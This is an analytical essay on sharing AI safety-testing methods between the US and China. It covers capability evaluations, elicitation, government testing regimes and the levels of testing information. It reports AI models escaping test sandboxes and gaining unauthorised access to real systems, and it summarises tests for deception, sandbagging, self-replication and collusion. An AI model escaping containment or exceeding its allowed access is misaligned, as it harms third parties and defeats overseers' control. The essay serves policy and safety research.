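# Sharing AI Safety-Testing Methods Between the United States and China

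## Who tests advanced AI models, and for which dangers

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI models, and specialists in both countries test those models for dangerous abilities. An American team might have a reliable test for whether a model can break into a company's computer network on its own, and a Chinese team might want to run that test on a new model. Officials in Washington would then have to decide whether the American team may share the test itself, only a general description of the method, or nothing. Sharing could leave both countries with better-tested models, but sharing too much could give a rival government attack techniques or help its companies build stronger systems.

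The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the group changes every few months. Frontier risks are the severe dangers that come with very capable models. Testers worry about biological and chemical weapons because a model might guide someone with modest training through work that once required an expert. They worry about cyberattack because models can now find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Loss of human control is harder to define. A model that works alone for hours might switch off the monitoring around it, copy itself to another machine, or carry on after people try to stop it. Testers look for this by giving a model an opportunity to misbehave and watching what it does. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading American companies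 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### One evaluation, step by step

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to perform at its best. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one such evaluation. CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is its British counterpart. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, the latest model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

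They first chose a danger, cyberattacks, and narrowed it to abilities they could measure. One was writing an exploit, a program that uses a known software flaw to break into a system. The other was carrying out an attack through a whole network.

Testers also need a task set, the problems that the model has to solve. For exploits they used ExploitBench, a public collection from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For the network attack they used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step path from first entry to final goal, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Task sets take specialist labour to build, and developers and governments often split the work. For example, in October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed through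 a partnership with CAISI, which should help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Test questions about weapons can themselves be hazardous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve sensitive national-security information that could leak to a partner.

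Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They can do this with prompts, tools, extra computing time or further training. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The American models in the comparison ran with their system-level protections switched off, so that refusals would not be mistaken for inability. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent institute, said when announcing new agreements with companies that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed.

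The number of attempts can change a test's conclusion. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, a team that stopped after three attempts would have had about a 73 percent chance of seeing no success, and might have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

A grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, then scores the answers. In both of these tests, the grader gave credit for partial progress. ExploitBench has a series of milestones that starts with reaching the flawed code and making it crash, and ends with arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached the final milestone in 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. Kimi K3 would have scored zero if only that milestone counted. With partial credit it scored 32 percent,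 ahead of the 24 percent scored by GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the network test, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5.

The testers then need something to compare the score with, ideally a threshold, which is a level of ability that the developer or a government has set in advance as the point where something must change. The Kimi K3 assessment has no threshold and compares the model with other models instead. UK AISI and CAISI put results from many tasks on one scale, using an approach borrowed from item response theory, the statistical methods exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower model has a 50 percent chance, the higher one has a chance of about 91 percent.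 Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

To judge whether any model is dangerous, and not just how the models rank, the testers had to infer from the simulation what the models could do in the real world. They concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They also noted that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

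Finally, the developer decides whether to publish the model, add protections, restrict it to selected customers or hold it back. Anthropic kept the first version of Mythos from the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Moonshot alone made the decision for Kimi K3. The assessment appeared on July 23, a week after the model's launch. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model by July 27.

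A safeguard test leaves a model's protections on and checks whether they stop a user who wants harmful help. These protections include training that leads the model to refuse and separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A very capable model can pass if its protections work, and a weaker one can fail, as Kimi K3 did when its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the evaluation. Readers need to know which kind of test produced a result, because a model that "did not help with the attack" may have lacked the skill or may have declined.

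### The American testers and the order of June 2026

Developers' own teams test a model first and can do so repeatedly during training. Outside the companies, CAISI has the broadest technical role. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot block a release. Its remit, set out on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. The page uses the name the centre took in autumn 2026; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

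CAISI is small for the job. In November 2026, ABC News reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, raised reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The Kimi K3 assessment still came out in July, but by November ABC News reported that publication had stopped. Chinese testers now have less chance of learning from American testers' reports than they did a year ago.

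Security agencies handle the testing that CAISI cannot do in the open. According to Asia Society, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, now leads testing for cyberattack risks.

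The NSA's role comes from an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires security agencies and the Treasury to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

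The testing is only partly voluntary. A company can decline to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and the agency need not tell the company the result (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Officials completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, so what is known comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release, which suggests a check near the end of development more than continuous monitoring. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said he wanted access to "all the models", though Defense One noted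 that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had supplied a model through it. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that attackers could use detailed offensive benchmarks to evaluate or improve their own systems, but that under full confidentiality, customers and researchers cannot judge whether officials apply the rules consistently. Full confidentiality also leaves American officials with little they could tell a foreign counterpart about the government's main cyber test.

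### The Chinese testers and the framework of September 2025

China requires AI models to be tested before release, which the United States does not do at federal level. Since 2023, companies have had to submit models to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the public, according to Domino Theory. The tests concern content security, which in practice means what a model will say, especially on politically sensitive subjects, so a model that is good at hacking could still pass.

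Other Chinese organisations test for frontier risks, with less formal backing. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has tested leading models for these risks and published results. Chinese developers also test their own models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, as the counterpart of the British, French and American institutes, but expects a new international organisation to take over much of its role. Several ministries and security services also have a stake, and Asia Society concludes that Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk. In both countries, people with testing expertise tend to lack the authority to make decisions.

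The closest thing to an official Chinese account of frontier risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released on September 15, 2025. It is guidance, not law. The main changes from the 2024 edition are a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the new version as a significant evolution in the risks it covers, which include misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alongside the Communist Party's established concern with information content. The framework also addresses the spread of open-source models. In a commentary on the regulator's website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that the core objective had moved from preventing risks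 to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025).

The two governments' documents overlap only in part. Both CAISI's remit and the Chinese framework cover chemical and biological weapons. Loss of control is prominent in the Chinese framework but absent from the American order, whose benchmark measures only cyber abilities. The Chinese framework grades risks but does not set up a government programme to test frontier models for them, so it contains no equivalent of the June order.

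### The gap between the models, and why open weights matter

In spring 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. These figures need not conflict, since a few points on a benchmark can take months to make up.

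Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. Testers can therefore retrain these models or run them for as long as their budget allows, without asking the developer's permission. The Kimi K3 assessment was more limited because it took place before the weights were released, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted the testers to a selection of their cyber tests. Open weights also make safety problems harder to fix after release. A company that finds a problem in a closed model can change the filters on its own servers or withdraw the model, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. A good result on a safeguard test is therefore much less reassuring for an open-weight model, and testers have to rely more on the capability evaluation.

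The American framework leaves out open-weight models. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending it to them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, but a voluntary scheme for American developers would have had little effect on Chinese models anyway. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. CAISI examines Chinese models under the administration's separate AI Action Plan, which, according to NIST, directs it to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. It can do much of this without Chinese cooperation, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, because the weights stay on company servers and only the developer can switch off the models' protections.

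## What counts as high-level information about testing

"High-level" information about testing is general information, as opposed to technical detail. The term has nothing to do with the rank of the people who exchange it. Supporters of an American-Chinese exchange rely on it because they want testers to compare methods without handing over the tests themselves, but the boundary is vague. "How we test for cyberattacks" could mean a paragraph in a press release or a folder of working attack programs. Ordering what testers know from the most general to the most specific gives eight levels:

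1. Which dangers testers look for, and what their terms mean.
2. When they run the tests, and who sees the results.
3. How they design a test and report its uncertainty.
4. The general-purpose software that runs tests of any kind.
5. Task sets and graders.
6. Elicitation recipes, the exact methods that draw out a model's best performance.
7. Results, including any weaknesses that the testers discovered.
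8. Access to the model itself.

More specific information is generally more sensitive, but there are exceptions. A test score that a company has already published is specific but harmless, while a general question about one biological danger can still reveal sensitive information.

### One test at all eight levels

For example, testers might check whether a model can break into a practice network, a group of computers they set up and disconnect from the internet.

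At level 1, two teams would tell each other that they test for cyberattacks that a model carries out without a person steering it. They would then have to agree on what counts as such an attack, because a team that gives the model a stolen password at the start is measuring something different from a team that makes it find its own way in, yet both might report that the model "broke in". At level 2, the teams would also tell each other whether they repeat the test after each large update, and whether the results go to the developer's managers, a government office or the public.

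Testers can explain test design, level 3, without describing any machine on the network. It covers the size of the network, whether anyone defends it, how long a human expert would need, how many attempts the model gets, when it earns partial credit, and the statistics. If a model gets through the whole network in one of ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3 percent to 45 percent. The testers then know that the model can do it but have little idea how often. If the model never succeeds, they need 59 failed attempts before they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent.

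The level 4 software starts the practice machines, passes the model's commands to them, records what happens, stops the run when the model has used up its budget, and sends the record to a grader. The same software could run tests on other subjects, such as a chemistry quiz.

From level 5 on, the information is specific to this test. The task set consists of the network's layout, the flaws the testers planted in it and the route from the first machine to the last. The grader has a list of checkpoints along that route. The elicitation recipe is the combination of instructions, tools and extra training that took the model furthest. The results show how far each model got, where it got stuck, any way around its refusals and any previously unknown flaw found in real software. Access means letting the other side run the model, perhaps with its protections off, or giving them the weights.

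### Where "high-level" ends

Information about testing is high-level if it meets two conditions. First, it would still be useful if the testers changed the model, the practice network and the method of attack. Second, nobody could use it directly to make a model better at the dangerous task. Definitions, timetables and general software meet or nearly meet both conditions. Task sets, results and access fail the first. Elicitation recipes often meet the first, since a recipe that works on one model may work on the next, but they fail the second because a developer can build them straight into a product.

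Proponents of an exchange make a similar distinction. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue that the two countries should discuss how to run safety tests but keep the content of the tests private. Testers would compare ways to structure red teams (groups that attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses) and ways to use other AI models in place of human experts. They would not share the exact methods for making models misbehave or the biological or chemical knowledge behind a test. Singer repeats this advice in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), written on the eve of the May summit in Beijing, and suggests that American officials work closely with developers so that nobody accidentally reveals intellectual property or security information.

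Test design is the hard case. Its statistics are safe to share, but a good design must also fairly measure the model's best performance, and explaining why a design works can easily reveal what made the model succeed. For example, advice to give the model enough attempts concerns only design, but advice to let it keep notes because models lose track halfway through already describes a simple elicitation technique.

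Biology has the same problem. Knight and Singer suggest discussing studies that measure whether people with different levels of expertise work faster or more accurately in a secure laboratory with help from an AI model than with published literature. The countries could compare laboratory security and the harmless experiments they use in place of dangerous ones. But choosing a good substitute requires knowing which steps of the dangerous work are difficult, so a tester who fully explained the choice would reveal some of that knowledge.

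Sharing a lesson about test design can also reveal a test's results. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The general lesson is that anyone running a practice network should check that it really is closed. But a tester could hardly explain why this had become urgent without revealing what the models had done. Anthropic published both the lesson and the incidents and encouraged other companies to carry out similar reviews, whereas a security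 agency might have kept both secret.

Some information about test design is therefore high-level and some is not. High-level information includes how to count attempts, report uncertainty, compare a model with human experts and contain it during a test, but not what improves the model's performance on the dangerous task or which step it fails at. Bucknall and colleagues come to a compatible conclusion by assessing whole areas of research. They consider written protocols easier to share than evaluations, because a protocol can set down what both sides already know. Within evaluation, they see less risk in work on its scientific foundations than in elicitation techniques. When participants cannot tell whether a subject is high-level, they can move to a more general one. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends moving to "broader approaches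 to testing" when officials judge a technical exchange too risky.

### Sorting subjects by what they could give away

Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings of experts who do not speak for their governments. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for subjects that these experts could discuss without leaking sensitive information. They were concerned about two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" spreads knowledge of how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals how advanced a country's systems are when its government would rather keep that private.

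Their list of lower-risk subjects starts with governance: what developers should do before releasing a model, how countries regulate AI, and which risks need international agreements. It also includes ways to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries, how AI could cause a catastrophe, and safety techniques that do little to make a model more useful, such as detecting when it behaves abnormally. The last subject is evaluation. For most of these subjects, the risk stays low on much the same condition, that participants avoid non-public technical details and non-public information about what anyone's models can do.

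Guest and Williams sort information about evaluations by danger as well as by generality. They separate offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive capabilities, which would help a model escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself to a server outside its developer's control. They consider the governance of evaluations a lower-risk subject, including how much access auditors should have and how to reward rigorous work. They would share technical details only for tests of evasive capabilities. They reason that testers often make a model better at what they are testing. A government could use an offensive ability against a rival, but it is harder to imagine one making a weapon out of a model that escapes all human control.

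Events since 2024 have weakened that distinction. The practice-network test is a test of offence, but the OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 used an unknown software flaw. Skilled intruders get into company networks the same way. Guest and Williams themselves noted that work by METR, an organisation that tests how well models act on their own, might help anyone trying to build better AI agents. The technical details of an escape test now need about as much care as those of a cyber test. The distinction still works for some other tests of oversight, such as those that check whether a model lies to its supervisors, because these need no hacking skill.

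The warning about disclosure applies even to the most general information. If a participant mentions that a company has started red-teaming for a particular danger, listeners may conclude that the company's models could pose it. If one delegation keeps returning to biological weapons designed with AI, the other may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the first has seen progress in that area. Some testing advice matters only for models above a certain level of ability, so anyone who offers it implies that they have such a model. A list of dangers is safest to share when it is already public or has been stable for so long that nobody can read a new discovery into it.

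### Parallel work and joint work

How much the two countries need to share depends on how closely they want to work together. Bucknall and colleagues define coordination as acknowledging shared views, or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. They define collaboration as pursuing shared goals together, and use cooperation to cover both. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions for AI but undertook no joint work. For collaboration, they cite the American and British institutes' joint testing of models. The Kimi K3 assessment was a later example of collaboration.

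With coordination, each country would build its own practice network, keep the layout secret and test its own models. The two would agree on what counts as a break-in, how many attempts to allow and how to report the result, so that each could interpret whatever the other chose to publish. The first three levels are enough for that. In a joint test, both teams would have to use the same tasks, agree on an elicitation method and see the results, and at least one team would need access to the other country's model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing can give a partner privileged access to both the testing systems and the models, which the partner could then compromise. Joint testing is difficult even between American companies. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test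 each other's public models.

Recent American proposals mostly favour coordination. Sheehan calls his version "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) adopts the idea and proposes regular meetings where specialists exchange testing protocols and red-teaming practice without bargaining over them.

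Joint work can stay general. American and Chinese officials could write a testing protocol together, which would be collaboration in the strict sense, without revealing any test problems. Governments can also coordinate without exchanging any methods, as the ministers in Seoul did.

### What is already public

Much of the material at the first four levels is already public online. American companies publish safety frameworks that set out the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take as their models become more capable. In China, a think tank under the industry ministry has released voluntary safety commitments signed by leading developers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents from the two countries, collected in April 2024 and read in their original languages.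 It finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracks except privacy. Two researchers rated each overlap by judgement, so the finding is rough, and the documents are somewhat dated.

Two delegations could endorse the same list of dangers but test for different things because they understand the words differently. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that such terms can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology and security from foreign threats.

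Developers reveal more in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named several of its cyber tests, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz, and reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed an earlier model on almost all the cyber tests in the card. Anthropic also reported that METR, an outside organisation, had tested the models, and that Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low". The card for version 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has sections on biological threats, cyberattacks and safeguards. Companies therefore publish some test results (level 7) as well as general information.

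Advice on test design is also public, though scattered. UK AISI and CAISI published the number of attempts and the token limit for Kimi K3's network test. Guest and Williams point to a METR paper that advises testers to allow for future improvements in training and supporting software when judging what a model can do. The paper also describes simulating actions such as sending phishing emails, so that the test harms nobody.

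General software is the most open level. The best-known example is *Inspect*, a free package that the UK AI Security Institute wrote and maintains. According to its documentation, an evaluation has three parts. A dataset holds the questions and target answers, "solvers" are the steps the model takes to reach its answer, and "scorers" grade that answer. In one sample evaluation, the model reads a short story in which someone moves an object after another person has left the room, and must work out where the absent person will look for it. The solvers ask the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer, and a model grades the result.

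Inspect can also isolate the code that a model writes, keep detailed logs and give the same task to people for comparison. It works with models that run on a tester's own computers, so a team in Shanghai could use it on a Chinese open-weight model without contacting anyone in Britain. The licence is open, and the institute was still updating the package in September 2026 (*inspect-ai 0.3.271*, 2026). The step-by-step reasoning and self-criticism in the sample are technically elicitation, but they are generic and so widely known that no government can now withhold them from a rival.

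Some task sets are also public. The UK AI Security Institute offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations with Inspect, and Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* lists cybersecurity and safeguards among their subjects. Testers keep other task sets private because a test loses its value once models have trained on its questions, a reason unrelated to China. In a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it had trained the model on the public test questions of a reasoning benchmark, although the scores it reported came from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. When Anthropic began keeping users' prompts for 30 days, some evaluators withheld their test questions from Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Testers who withhold questions from the company whose model they are testing are unlikely to share them with a foreign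 laboratory.

Most outsiders still cannot use the strongest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping access out of the talks.

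### What a conversation could add

Sharing public material has little downside, but it may also achieve little. Chinese testers can already download Inspect and read Anthropic's system cards, so a delegation would not need to fly to Washington to hear them summarised.

Talking is still useful because written reports leave things out. A published report on the practice-network test might give the number of attempts and the final score but leave out the designs that the team abandoned, the grader that gave points for the wrong thing, or the checks that convinced everyone that the network was closed. A tester could explain these in an afternoon and answer questions. Sheehan sees another benefit. American officials cannot simply believe Chinese counterparts who say that they take a risk seriously, but a detailed discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it.

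RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that earlier contacts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety technology. It also concludes that a lack of such contacts hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. This is some evidence that talking early makes later cooperation easier, but it does not show how much an AI tester would learn from a meeting beyond what is in the published papers.

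The benefit of conversation probably varies by level. Conversation is well suited to settling definitions, where the risk is low and a misunderstanding could make two sets of results impossible to compare. It could add most on test design, where practical experience matters and authors leave much of it out, but a frank answer there is also most likely to reveal an elicitation method or a result. For general software there is little left to explain, although Bucknall and colleagues argue that common tools would help countries interpret and build on each other's evaluations.

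## What each country could gain from the other's better testing

The case for sharing testing methods appeals to self-interest. An American official who helps Chinese developers test their models hopes that fewer dangerous models will reach people who could use them against Americans, and a Chinese official can hope for the same from better American tests. The argument has five premises:

1. A dangerous model released in one country can harm the other.
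2. Some developers test too little, or test badly.
3. They do so partly because they lack good methods, and not only because they lack the will.
4. General information from abroad would improve their tests.
5. Better tests would change what they release.

If any of these premises fails for a particular developer, sharing will not make that developer's models safer. If each of the last four had a 70 percent chance of holding when the ones before it held, all four would hold only about 24 percent of the time. That might still be enough to justify sharing information that a country loses little by giving, but strong evidence for the first premise cannot make up for weak evidence for the last.

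### Harm that crosses the border

A criminal or terrorist group can use a model from either country against targets in the other. Singer argues that neither government can contain such misuse alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy makes a similar argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for cooperation, and would start with cyberattacks and biology.

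The premise is strongest for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, divides the people who might misuse such a model into four groups. They range from ordinary users, who run whatever they can download, to teams with about as much money and computing power as the developer. The developer cannot give the model to some of these groups and withhold it from others. An ordinary user cannot retrain a very large model, but one professional team can strip out the protections and upload the result for everyone else.

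Attackers already use freely available AI. Researchers at the company Dream found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The harm that one more release would add is less certain. If attackers can already get the same help easily elsewhere, a new open-weight model adds little. Tse and colleagues call this added harm "marginal risk" and note that most evaluations do not measure it systematically. A Chinese model that trails the American leaders by some months could still add risk, because the best American models are closed and have protections, so an attacker would compare the Chinese model with the models they can actually use. The UK AI Security Institute made this point in July 2026, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI (2026), warning that defenders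 have "a short window to prepare" before today's leading cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards.

The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights increase it. Closed models can also escape control, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they reached Hugging Face's live systems. Axios reported that Hugging Face then investigated the breach with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, after the guardrails on American models had blocked the work.

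The two countries would not gain equally. Americans have a strong interest in better tests of Chinese models, because many of the best are open-weight and a developer can't undo a mistake once the weights are released. China's interest in better American tests depends more on the risk that a closed model escapes, a thief copies its weights, or a user gets past its protections. Better Chinese tests would also protect people in China, because criminals there can get open-weight Chinese models as easily as criminals in the United States can.

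### How well developers test today

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese frontier-risk testing comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025) reported tests of 18 models in seven risk areas. Eight of the models were Chinese (from DeepSeek and Alibaba), nine were American, and one was French. Anyone could download 13 of them. Before testing for dangers, the researchers measured each model's general ability with 12 benchmarks on subjects such as coding and mathematics. They used OpenCompass, a Chinese software package, for most of these benchmarks and named Britain's Inspect as their other framework.

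Their thresholds have two levels. A red line is an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. The researchers set the lines by considering where a model would run, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities that harm would require. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the protections and control who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

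| Risk area | What the researchers tested | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; turning a software flaw into a working exploit | All models green |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusal of dangerous requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
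| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on a test | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the assigned goal in AI development while pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights and software to another machine | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents working together to defraud people | No zone assigned |

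No model crossed a red line. The researchers did not assign a zone for collusion because that risk can't be determined from one model's abilities alone. Newer models had gradually lower safety scores in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. These results are now old, and a green rating for cyber offence in mid-2025 is weak evidence about a model like Kimi K3.

The quality of the work matters more here than the ratings. According to Singer, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the laboratory's results were similar to Anthropic's. His remark is not a replication, but he was in a good position to compare. The laboratory's later report, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), sets harder cyber scenarios, measures how well one model persuades another, examines agents that change for the worse as they extend their own memory and tools, and tests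 ways to reduce the dangers. It covers five areas but leaves out collusion, as well as biology and chemistry, where the first report was least able to reach a conclusion.

Other Chinese institutes build such tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier-risk test suite that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners published in February 2026. That month CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. By the end of 2024, Concordia's database held more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published work on frontier safety (AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review*).

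The developers themselves have published much less. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, has since helped write the open-weight framework, which sets out a general procedure but does not report the company's own test results. A company that publishes nothing may still test in private, so these facts are better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how much they test.

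There is some direct evidence of poor quality. CAICT tested models that write code and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Concordia AI, which monitors 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* that developers' assessments of their own models are not standardised or independently verified. American companies can also test badly, as the escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments showed. Singer describes tests in both countries as "nascent, largely nonstandardized, and technically complex". The second premise therefore holds in both countries, although nobody outside the companies can say how large the problem is.

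### Missing methods and missing will

Foreign advice can help a developer that tests poorly because its staff do not know how to test well, but not one that knows how and prefers to spend the time and computing power on something else.

The unfulfilled Seoul commitments look more like a lack of will. By 2025 several American companies had published frameworks that a Chinese company could have used as a model, and writing one requires no secret technique. The Chinese government has not forced companies to meet the commitments either. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing saw no unacceptable risk in any of them. They may have had reasons to welcome the releases, which put Chinese technology into workflows around the world.

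Official interest has grown, however. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI, and that the standards committee TC260 had issued version 3.0 of its safety framework. If the government starts requiring tests for these risks, companies that had no reason to learn the methods will need them quickly.

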